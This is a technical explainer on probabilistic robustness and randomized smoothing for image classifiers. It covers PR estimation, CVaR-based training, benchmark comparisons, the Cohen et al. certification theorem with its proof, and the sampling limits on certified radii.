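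A rough calculation shows how much this could gain. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image moves independently and uniformly by up to e. The worst case requires b > e‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, gives

$$\Pr[\,b+a\cdot\delta\le 0\,]\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{b^2}{2e^2\|a\|_2^2}\right)$$

so a b of 4.29e‖a‖₂ is enough for 99.99%. If all the weights have the same size, ‖a‖₁ is 55.4 times ‖a‖₂, and the probabilistic certificate would cover a radius almost 13 times as large.

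Weng and colleagues report smaller gains, up to about 1.8 times over CROWN and 3.5 times over CNN-Cert. This is likely because the linear bounds have to hold over the whole perturbation set and loosen as the set grows. The 99.99% that they call confidence is a probability over perturbations, not the confidence of a sampling procedure, since the method draws no samples.

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

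All of these methods assume that the tester knows how the perturbations arise. People usually pick uniform or Gaussian noise for convenience, but the choice affects the measured PR. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods for PR, tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network under three kinds of noise at the same nominal radius of 0.12. On images the network classified correctly without noise, its average PR was 47% under uniform noise, 31% under Gaussian noise and 30% under Laplace noise.

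Wang and colleagues respond by searching for the distribution that gives the lowest PR. They define non-parametric PR as this minimum over an admissible set of distributions. Their estimator represents the distribution as a mixture of Gaussians. In its input-dependent form, a small network takes the image as input and outputs the weight, centre and spread of each component. The estimator draws perturbations from the mixture, enlarges them to the size of the image while keeping them within the allowed limit, and adjusts the mixture to shrink the correct label's lead. It then measures PR under the learned distribution with ordinary Monte Carlo sampling.

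They prove that, on average over inputs,

worst-case accuracy ≤ non-parametric PR ≤ PR under any one admissible distribution.

If the admissible set includes every distribution, the first two are equal, because a distribution may put all its probability on the single most harmful perturbation, which is the one an adversary would choose. The measure is therefore useful only if the set is restricted, for example to "any noise this sensor could produce", and somebody has to justify that restriction.

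The estimator that Wang and colleagues call conservative gives lower figures than the usual fixed distributions. But its search may miss the worst mixture, so its estimate can be higher than the true minimum, much as worst-case accuracy is overestimated when an attack fails.

### Training against most perturbations

Adversarial training minimizes the highest loss in the perturbation set, even if only a minute fraction of perturbations comes near it. Robey and colleagues ignore the worst fraction ρ. They replace the maximum with the ρ-essential supremum, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ:

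$$\rho\text{-ess sup}\;\ell=\min\{u:\Pr_{\delta}[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)>u]\le\rho\}$$

At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary maximum, except that it ignores sets of perturbations with zero probability. At ρ = 0.5 it is the median loss.

Quantiles like this are hard to optimize, because they are neither smooth nor convex. Robey and colleagues therefore minimize an upper bound that portfolio managers use, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). For a continuous distribution it is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, and it equals

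$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\max(\ell-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Suppose that two of 20 sampled perturbations of an image give losses of 3.0 and 5.0, and that the next highest loss is 0.9. With ρ = 0.1, the ρ-essential supremum excludes the two worst perturbations and is 0.9, whereas the CVaR is the average of those two, 4.0. Minimizing the CVaR instead still lowers an upper bound on the ρ-essential supremum, but it focuses training on the losses that the original objective was meant to exclude.

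For each batch of images, the training loop draws 20 random perturbations per image and computes their losses. It raises an image's α if more than a fraction ρ of that image's losses reach α, and lowers α otherwise. After several such rounds, it updates the network using only the perturbations whose loss exceeds α. Unlike adversarial training, it never computes gradients with respect to the image.

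Twenty samples are too few for a small ρ. At ρ = 0.01 and the step size that Robey and colleagues used, α falls by 1 in a round where no loss reaches it and rises by 4 if a single loss does. Cross-entropy losses on well-classified images are far below 1, so α swings widely around the value it should settle on. Robey and colleagues noticed that larger values of ρ gave better ProbAcc and suggested instability as the reason. They chose ρ by cross-validation from a list that went up to 4.0, although a share cannot exceed 1. For ρ above 1, the rule lowers α in every round. Once α is below all the losses, every perturbation counts equally, and the method becomes ordinary training on noisy copies. The ρ in training is therefore a hyperparameter that need not match the tolerance in ProbAcc(ρ).

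### The cost in a Gaussian model

Robey and colleagues also argue that tolerating a few failures removes the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. In Proposition 4.1, they consider a linear classifier and two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, centred at +μ and −μ, each with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The perturbation is uniform in an ℓ2 ball whose radius e is smaller than the length of μ.

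As in the linear example of the previous section, a perturbation matters only through its component towards the decision boundary. Let v be the shift in that direction that a random perturbation exceeds with probability ρ. The best classifier for tolerance ρ is the one that would be best for clean data if each centre were closer to the boundary by v. For large d,

$$v\approx\frac{e\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d}\ \text{ for }\rho>0,\qquad v=e\ \text{ for }\rho=0$$

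where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For any fixed ρ above zero, v shrinks as the dimension grows. At ρ = 0 it stays at e.

When the classes are equally common, their centres are at distance 2 from the boundary, and e = 1, the best clean error is 2.3%. In 3,072 dimensions, 2.5% of inputs are misclassified or fail under more than 1% of perturbations. This share rises to 2.8% with a tolerance of one in a million and to 15.9% with no tolerance. In 100 dimensions, a tolerance of 1% gives about 3.8%, so the benefit comes from high dimension.

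The proposition compares the error under perturbation with the best possible clean error, so it does not measure lost clean accuracy. When the classes are equally common, the best classifier is the same at every ρ, including zero, and choosing it loses no clean accuracy. A loss appears when the classes are not equally common. If one class makes up 90% of the data, the classifier built for the worst case has a clean error of 1.9%, versus 1.2% for the best clean classifier. The classifier for ρ = 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions stays at 1.2%.

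The result also depends on the radius of the ℓ2 ball staying fixed as d grows. For uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball of fixed radius e, the random shift in any fixed direction has a standard deviation of e/√3, whatever the value of d, while the worst-case shift grows to as much as e√d. The ratio of adversarial to random shifts therefore still grows, but the loss in clean accuracy from tolerating noise does not go to zero. Robey and colleagues ran their experiments with ℓ∞ perturbations.

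A companion result shows that, for any threshold ρ₀ below one half, there is a family of classifiers for which learning at tolerance ρ₀ needs no more training data, up to a constant factor, than ordinary learning. Learning the same family with zero tolerance needs data in proportion to log₂(1/ρ₀), which is about 6.6 for ρ₀ = 1%. The classifiers in this family make errors in tiny regions that only a worst-case learner has to track. The result proves that such problems exist but leaves open whether image classification is one of them.

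### Two denominators and two rankings

Robey and colleagues trained a mid-sized network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with each method. They limited perturbations to 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm, using uniform noise to measure ProbAcc and PGD for the attack. The third column below is ProbAcc divided by clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(0.01) | ProbAcc ÷ clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
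|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 79.17% | 83.9% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 97.6% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 94.4% | 0.71% |

Probabilistically robust training keeps almost all of the clean accuracy and has the highest ProbAcc. Robey and colleagues report that it leads every baseline by more than six points, but the lead is 6.2 points over PGD training and only 5.65 over DALE, a variant of adversarial training that is their strongest baseline on this measure. Its accuracy under attack is no better than that of standard training. On MNIST, it barely leads adversarial training on ProbAcc, 98.54% to 98.34%, and its accuracy under attack is 26%, compared with 94% for adversarial training.

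ProbAcc counts an image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation as a failure, so a network with low clean accuracy can't score well. Dividing ProbAcc by clean accuracy gives approximately the share of correctly classified images that are also stable. Adversarial training leads on that measure, 97.6% to 94.4%.

Zhang and colleagues use the second denominator throughout *PRBench*, which covers 229 models, seven datasets, ten architectures and 13 training methods. Their main finding is that adversarial training improves PR "for free", and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at PR. They also say that Robey and colleagues' evaluation may be inconsistent because it includes misclassified images, since a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any meaningful way.

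That objection does not apply to the published definition of ProbAcc, which requires the correct label and so gives a network no credit for consistently wrong predictions. One of the sources that *PRBench* quotes in support of the objection says a misclassified sample should have a robustness of zero, as it does in the original formula. The benchmark itself divides by all test images when it measures accuracy under attack.

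Multiplying the paper's ProbAcc figures by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that are both correctly classified and stable. These results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of radius 0.03. The attack is Carlini–Wagner, which optimizes the gap between class scores instead of the usual loss.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(0.01), correct images only | ProbAcc(0.01), all images | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per epoch |
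|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0.02% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 49.18% | 30 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 98.14% | 85.9% | 47.06% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 47.39% | 160 |

Measured over all images, PGD training is three points worse than standard training. Adding uniform noise to the training images works best and takes the least computation of the methods. Adversarial training makes correct predictions more stable but reduces their number, so it provides PR without further loss only for someone who has already accepted lower clean accuracy.

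When the perturbation radius is four times as large, at 0.12, average accuracy over all images under uniform noise is about 45% for standard training, 66% for uniform-noise training and 80% for PGD training. KL-PGD, a variant whose attack is designed to change the network's whole output distribution instead of raising the loss on the correct label, reaches 83%. But training on Gaussian noise also reaches 80%, with a clean accuracy of 93.32%. On this evidence, a developer who worries only about random noise has little reason to accept PGD training's ten-point loss in clean accuracy.

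The CVaR row also differs from the original report. Clean accuracy is four points lower, and training takes twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues describe their method as needing considerably less computation. The model's accuracy was 33% under a 20-step PGD attack and zero under Carlini–Wagner. This pattern is typical of gradient masking, so the 33% probably reflects a weak attack rather than real robustness.

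*PRBench* reports that methods based on random noise generalize better, meaning that their training and test results differ less. For PGD training, it reports a gap of 11.4 points in PR at radius 0.03. This gap presumably counts misclassified images too, because the PR of correctly classified images is already 99.63% on the test set and could be at most 0.37 points higher in training. Much of the gap may therefore be the usual difference between training and test accuracy.

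### Hybrids of adversarial and random training

AT-PR, the last row of the table, comes from *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), which shares authors with *PRBench*. An isolated adversarial example hardly affects PR, because random noise almost never hits it. AT-PR therefore looks for large regions of misclassified images. It runs PGD from several starting points, estimates how far the misclassified region extends around each adversarial example before any image is classified correctly, and trains on the example with the largest such region.

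In *PRBench*, AT-PR has 2.5 points more clean accuracy than PGD training, but it is about two points less accurate under attack and takes more than five times as long to train. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) also compares the two methods using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but finds AT-PR less accurate than PGD training both on clean data and under attack.

Their own method starts from two probability distributions over images. One is a Gaussian around the original image. The other gives each image a weight that grows exponentially with the classifier's loss, so it favours misclassified images. Adversarial examples lie where the two overlap, and the aim of training is to push them apart. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove a lower bound on PR in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. When written out, the bound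 reduces to

$$1-\mathrm{PR}\le\frac{\text{average loss under Gaussian noise}}{\text{smallest loss at which the classifier fails}}$$

This is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. With the cross-entropy loss, the denominator is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because a misclassified image gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. If the denominator equals ln 2, guaranteeing a PR of 99% requires an average loss below 0.007.

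The natural way to improve this bound is to lower the average loss under Gaussian noise, which ordinary noise training already does. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that in the idealized version of their method, the training gradient converges to the gradient of this average loss. Their experiments don't include a network trained on noise, though that is the most obvious comparison given the theory.

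The algorithm they run is closer to adversarial training. It generates one adversarial example per image, in 100 gradient steps with a little added noise, and gives each example in the batch a weight proportional to exp(−0.001 × loss). The weight is meant to reduce the influence of extreme examples, but a loss of 10 lowers it by only 1%. Removing the weights reduced PR by three points in two of their four settings, by less than one in a third, and not at all in the fourth. Such small differences in weight seem unlikely to have caused these drops, and the published tables give one figure per method, with no measure of variation across repeated runs.

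These are the main results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. CLP is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The PR figures are averages over 100 perturbations per image at two noise scales. They exceed clean accuracy, so they must be computed only on correctly classified images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PR at 0.1 | PR at 0.2 | Accuracy under PGD |
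|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.00% | 95.26% | 77.03% | 45.80% |
| CLP | 83.23% | 95.37% | 78.77% | 44.11% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 95.25% | 78.22% | 40.58% |
| Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 82.44% | 95.53% | 80.62% | 32.53% |

Compared with PGD training, the new method gains 0.3 points of PR at the smaller scale and 3.6 at the larger, but loses 13 points under attack, which is a large drop for anyone who expects an attacker. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call the decrease nominal and attribute it to their deliberate neglect of extreme cases. The gain at the smaller scale also disappears when all test images are counted, because CLP's higher clean accuracy puts it ahead, 79.4% to 78.8%.

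### When noise is the right threat model

PR is the right measure when perturbations aren't chosen to fool the classifier. Wang and colleagues mention sensor noise, background vibration and temperature drift in a camera. For such perturbations, noise training lowers clean accuracy by about a point in *PRBench*, and a worst-case guarantee would protect against perturbations that the camera will practically never produce. Users mostly care how often the system is right under realistic noise, so the denominator of PR should include every image.

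Even then, a PR of 99.9% means one failure in a thousand only if each image gets new random noise. A scratched lens or a steady temperature drift applies nearly the same perturbation to every frame. If that perturbation causes a failure, the failure may continue for as long as the camera is pointed at the same scene.

Wang and colleagues also extend PR to unsophisticated attackers who try random noise by brute force. PR describes only a single attempt, so this claim needs a limit on the number of attempts, and it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, differs from brute force mainly in keeping changes that bring the image closer to a wrong label, and PR offers no protection against an attacker who does that.

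## How randomized smoothing turns noise into a worst-case guarantee

A classifier that is stable under random noise may still fail against every deliberate attack. But randomized smoothing can build a second classifier from it, and the more stable the first is under noise, the larger the adversarial perturbation the second provably resists.

### The smoothed classifier

The base classifier f can be any function that assigns labels, such as a neural network. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

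$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr_{\eta}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Randomized smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise to each pixel value, with the same standard deviation σ for every input. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, while the radii the method can certify at this noise level are below 2. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random change drowns out the small adversarial one.

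Although its definition involves noise, g is deterministic. It always gives an image the same label because the probabilities for that image are fixed. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so a program has to estimate them by sampling.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then returns A for every perturbed input x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

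$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326. The theorem assumes nothing else about f, so it applies to networks too large for other certification methods. With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof for two labels, A and B, considers a single perturbation δ. The noisy copies of x follow a Gaussian centred at x, and those of x + δ follow the same Gaussian shifted to x + δ. The proof assumes only that f assigns A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, with p_A above one half, and must show that f also assigns A to more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ.

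The two Gaussians differ in a simple way. At any point z, the density of the second divided by the density of the first is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance.

The worst base classifier is the one that assigns A to a share p_A of the first group but to as little of the second group as possible. To achieve this, it should assign A where the ratio is lowest, since those points lose the most probability when the centre moves. They form a half-space H, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ:

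$$H=\big\{z:\ \delta\cdot(z-x)\le\sigma\|\delta\|\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\big\}$$

The component of the noise along δ is normal with standard deviation σ, so H contains exactly a share p_A of the first group.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best test for telling two distributions apart, shows that no other region is worse. Let t be the density ratio on the boundary of H. Let S be any other region that contains at least a share p_A of the first group, and write P₁ and P₂ for probabilities under the first and second Gaussian. The part of S outside H must have at least as much P₁-probability as the part of H outside S. Outside H the density ratio is above t, and inside H it is at most t. Therefore

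$$P_2(S\setminus H)\ \ge\ t\,P_1(S\setminus H)\ \ge\ t\,P_1(H\setminus S)\ \ge\ P_2(H\setminus S)$$

Adding the overlap of S and H to both ends gives P₂(S) ≥ P₂(H).

It remains to calculate P₂(H). The perturbation moves the centre of the Gaussian towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, or ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, so

$$P_2(H)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which completes the proof.

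The last formula also shows how quickly A's guaranteed share of the votes falls as an adversary's perturbation grows. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 99%, A keeps at least 90.8% of the votes under a perturbation of length 0.5 and at least 62.8% under one of length 1.0. The guaranteed share falls to 50% at length 1.163, which is R.

With more than two labels, the proof applies the same argument twice. One half-space limits how far the share of A can fall, and another, at the opposite end of the same direction, limits how far the share of any other label can rise. The radius is the perturbation length at which the two limits are equal.

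### Two meanings of tight

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius cannot be improved without more information about f. For any perturbation longer than R, the classifier made of half-spaces has the required probabilities p_A and p_B, but its smoothed version no longer returns A at the perturbed input. A method that uses only p_A, p_B and σ therefore cannot certify any larger set that contains the ball of radius R.

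For a linear base classifier with two labels, R is also the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged, because more than half of a Gaussian's probability lies on the same side of a flat boundary as its centre. For an input at distance m from the boundary, p_A is Φ(m/σ), so the theorem gives R = m for every σ.

For other base classifiers, R can be far smaller than the true robust radius. Cohen and colleagues construct an example with a single input value and σ = 1. Suppose f returns B for values between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At zero, 54% of noisy copies fall outside the interval, and at any other point the share is higher. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A everywhere, and no perturbation can change its label. But the theorem uses only the 54%, so at zero it certifies a radius of just 0.1. Even when the vote shares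 are known exactly, certified accuracy is only a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy.

### From differential privacy to the tight bound

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) proved the first guarantee of this kind, for a method called PixelDP. Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomized computation can reveal about any single record in a database. PixelDP treats an image as the database and its pixel values as the records.

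Their version of the privacy condition has two parameters, β and γ. For any perturbation up to length r, the probability of any set of outputs may grow to at most e^β times its old value plus γ. The share of the top label can then fall no lower than (p_A − γ)/e^β, and the share of any other label can rise no higher than e^β p_B + γ. The prediction is safe if the first number exceeds the second, which is true when

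$$p_A>e^{2\beta}p_B+(1+e^{\beta})\gamma$$

A standard formula relates σ, r, β and γ for Gaussian noise, and solving it for the largest safe r gives the certified radius. The formula holds only when β is at most 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 0.57σ, even if every noisy copy gets the same label.

The table compares this bound with two others, taking p_B = 1 − p_A. The middle bound follows from the total variation argument of Pinot and colleagues, which requires the top label's probability to exceed the runner-up's by twice the distance between the two distributions.

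| Share of votes for the top label (p_A) | Differential privacy | Total variation | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.24σ | 0.77σ | 0.84σ |
| 90% | 0.39σ | 1.05σ | 1.28σ |
| 99% | 0.55σ | 1.32σ | 2.33σ |
| 99.9% | 0.57σ | 1.35σ | 3.09σ |

The bounds differ most when the vote is nearly unanimous. The total variation bound also levels off, at 1.35σ, because it assumes that every probability can change by the same maximum amount. A share of 99.9% cannot fall as quickly as a share of 60%, and only the bound in the last column fully accounts for this. Li and colleagues proved an intermediate result in 2018 using Rényi divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions.

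Differential privacy can give the exact radius of Cohen and colleagues, so the looseness did not come from differential privacy itself. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) derives this radius from f-differential privacy, a later definition that replaces the two parameters with a curve. For each false-alarm rate, the curve gives the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve in telling two inputs apart. For Gaussian noise the best test is a half-space, so the curve contains the same information as the Neyman–Pearson proof.

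This route has a practical advantage because privacy theory includes rules for combining several noisy measurements of the same data. Lyu and colleagues show that two measurements with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂ give the same guarantee as one with noise level σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². Two measurements at σ = 1 therefore give the same guarantee as one at about 0.71. The rule holds even if the second measurement depends on the result of the first. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the approach to a longer sequence of image-denoising steps.

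### Predicting and certifying from samples

To predict a label, Cohen and colleagues' algorithm classifies n noisy copies of the input and compares the two labels with the most votes. It computes the probability that a fair coin would split those votes at least as unevenly. If this p-value is at most α, it returns the leading label, and otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a label other than g(x) is at most α.

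When only two labels receive votes and α = 0.001, the classifier abstains unless the leading label gets at least 67 of 100 votes, or about 5,165 of 10,000. The required share falls as the number of noisy copies grows, so the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained less often with more copies. Between 100 and 10,000 copies, its correct answers rose by 4 percentage points and its wrong answers by 7, so most of the close votes were on images that g gets wrong.

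A certificate requires a lower bound on p_A as well as a label. The algorithm:

1. classifies a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and takes the most common label as the candidate
2. classifies a much larger number of fresh copies, usually 100,000, and counts the votes for the candidate
3. computes a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α
4. returns the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound) if the bound exceeds one half, and otherwise abstains.

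Using fresh copies prevents a selection error. Suppose two labels each have a true share of exactly 50%. If the algorithm chose whichever label led in the large sample and then bounded its share using the same votes, either label could produce a false certificate, and the probability of one would be about 2α. Choosing the candidate beforehand avoids this. A wrong candidate rarely leads to a false certificate, because its true share is at most one half and the algorithm will abstain with probability at least 1 − α.

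For the third step, Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If k of n copies vote for the candidate, the bound is the share p that satisfies

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}=\alpha$$

At this value of p, k or more votes would occur with probability α, and at any smaller value they would be less likely. The bound is still standard. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure with 10,000 to 100,000 copies per input, and *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) uses the bound in its proofs.

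The algorithm sets p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining votes went to one label. This can make the certified radius smaller than the theorem allows. If A has 60% of the votes and no other label has more than 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.77σ and the simplified one gives 0.25σ. If A has 45% and the other labels still have at most 10% each, the full formula gives 0.58σ, but the simplified one cannot certify anything. Cohen and colleagues accept the smaller radius because, in their experiments, most of the votes that did not go to the top label went to a single runner-up.

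### A worked certificate and the limit on its radius

Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies vote for the candidate. The observed share is 99%, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 98.90%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is 2.290, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.290, or about 1.15. If the true share were known to be exactly 99%, the radius would be 1.16, so sampling uncertainty reduces it by less than 2%.

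With fewer copies the reduction is larger. These are the radii for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies | Radius if 99% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | 1.91 |

The last column is the largest radius that each sample size can certify. When all n copies agree, the Clopper–Pearson bound simplifies to α^(1/n), and the radius is

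$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

For 100,000 copies this is about 3.81σ. Even if f returned the same label for every input, so that no perturbation could change the prediction, the certified radius could not exceed that value. Certifying 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ about 24 million. Plots of certified accuracy against radius drop abruptly to zero at 3.81σ because of the limited sample size, not because every image becomes vulnerable at that distance.

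Some of the limit comes from the confidence bound. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, explains that Clopper–Pearson is conservative because n votes can produce only n + 1 different bounds. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, the bound can never exceed 93.3%, so for any true share above that it is always valid, although it needs to be valid only 99.9% of the time. Voráček removes this conservatism by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 to interpolate between neighbouring bounds, and proves that the resulting interval is the best possible for this problem. The gain is small for 100,000 unanimous votes, where the limit rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ if the random number is 0.5.

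### What is certain and what is only probable

The theorem holds for every perturbation shorter than R, provided p_A is at least its lower bound. α covers only the defender's sampling error, which here means setting that bound above the true p_A.

Lecuyer and colleagues draw the same distinction for their certificate. It already allows for the worst effect that γ can have on the vote, so γ is not the certificate's failure probability, though it can look like one because it lets a privacy guarantee fail on rare outputs. If a program could compute the vote shares exactly, the certificate would be deterministic.

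At α = 0.001, at most ten in 10,000 certificates would be false on average, and even those would often be nearly right. A bound that is too high is usually only slightly too high, so the provable radius is a little smaller than the stated one, and the nearest adversarial example may still be further away than either. For certified accuracy at a fixed radius r, such an error matters only if the provable radius is below r and the stated one is above it.

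Cohen and colleagues also derive a correction for the whole test set. If the algorithm certifies a share c of m test images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(c-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}}-\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right)$$

With α = ρ = 0.001, a measured certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images becomes at least 48.0%. On 10,000 images, the correction would be about 0.2 percentage points. The paper's main results omit this correction and are therefore called approximate certified accuracy.

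Making α much smaller reduces the certified radius only slightly. At α = 10⁻⁷, which gives 99.9% confidence that 10,000 certificates all hold at once, the radius in the worked case falls from 1.145 to about 1.13, and the limit for unanimous votes falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

Voráček describes α as a failure budget that one test uses up, so a defender who finds 100,000 copies too few cannot add more and recompute the bound. His solution is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α. One version updates the bound only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and gives the update at 2^k copies a budget of α/(k(k+1)). These budgets add up to α, so the defender can stop at any time. This flexibility slightly reduces the maximum radius, which at 131,072 unanimous votes is 3.73σ instead of the 3.88σ from a single planned test.

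### Using certificates in a deployed system

If an adversary moves an image almost to the edge of its certified ball, the theorem still guarantees that A has the most votes, but A's lead may be tiny. A deployed system relies on a sample of the votes, so it will usually abstain when the lead is that small. An adversary can therefore stop the system from answering without breaking any certificate.

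Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a clear lead. The formula for P₂(H) gives this radius directly. For A to keep at least 60% of the votes, the perturbation must be shorter than

$$\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(0.6)\big)$$

In the worked example, this reduces the radius from 1.145 to 1.02. Within that smaller radius, a classifier predicting from 1,000 noisy copies would abstain on at most about one query in a thousand.

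Repeated queries are another risk, because each query draws new noise and α limits the chance of error for each prediction separately. Lecuyer and colleagues say an attacker can raise the chance of a false certificate only by resubmitting an input or by controlling the system's source of random numbers. Choosing a smaller α reduces the risk from repeated queries.

A system can also certify each image as it arrives, even if an adversary has already altered it. If g is constant within distance R of the received image, and the adversary moved the original by less than R, then g gives both images the same label. The system could act only on predictions with a large enough R and send the rest to a person. Lecuyer and colleagues tested this policy on CIFAR-10 with a required radius of 0.05. More than 60% of the images passed, and the predictions on them were 93.9% accurate. A certified label can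 still be wrong, because g may also misclassify the original image.

### Accuracy on ImageNet in 2019

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives useful radii only if f classifies noisy images well. A clean training set contains no such images, and Lecuyer and colleagues found that training without noise left almost no certified accuracy. Researchers therefore usually train f on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ used for smoothing. Cohen and colleagues found that training with a different noise level lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to lower it more than too much.

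Noise also hides details that the network would otherwise use, which reduces clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured this loss with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on 500 ImageNet images. The first column of results is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier on unaltered images, and the others are its certified accuracy at four ℓ2 radii.

| Noise level (σ) | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
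|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros appear because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. A summary table in the paper lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 57%. But σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius of 2.0 with 100,000 copies, and the paper's detailed results show that the 19% belongs to σ = 1, where clean accuracy is 44%.

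The best σ depends on the radius. To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, f has to label at least 97.7% of noisy copies correctly, since 0.5 is 2σ and Φ(2) is 0.977. The requirement falls to 84.1% with σ = 0.5 and to 69.1% with σ = 1, but more noise also makes the image harder for f to recognize. At radius 0.5, this difficulty outweighs the lower requirement, and certified accuracy falls from 49% to 46% to 38% as σ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1.

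Cohen and colleagues plot results for an undefended ResNet-50 but do not give its clean accuracy as a number. The closest published baseline in this early work is the 77.5% that Lecuyer and colleagues report for Inception-v3, a different ImageNet network. Compared with that baseline, smoothing lowers clean accuracy by about 10 percentage points at σ = 0.25, 20 at σ = 0.5 and 33 at σ = 1. These figures are approximate because the architectures differ and a 500-image sample has a standard error of about two points.

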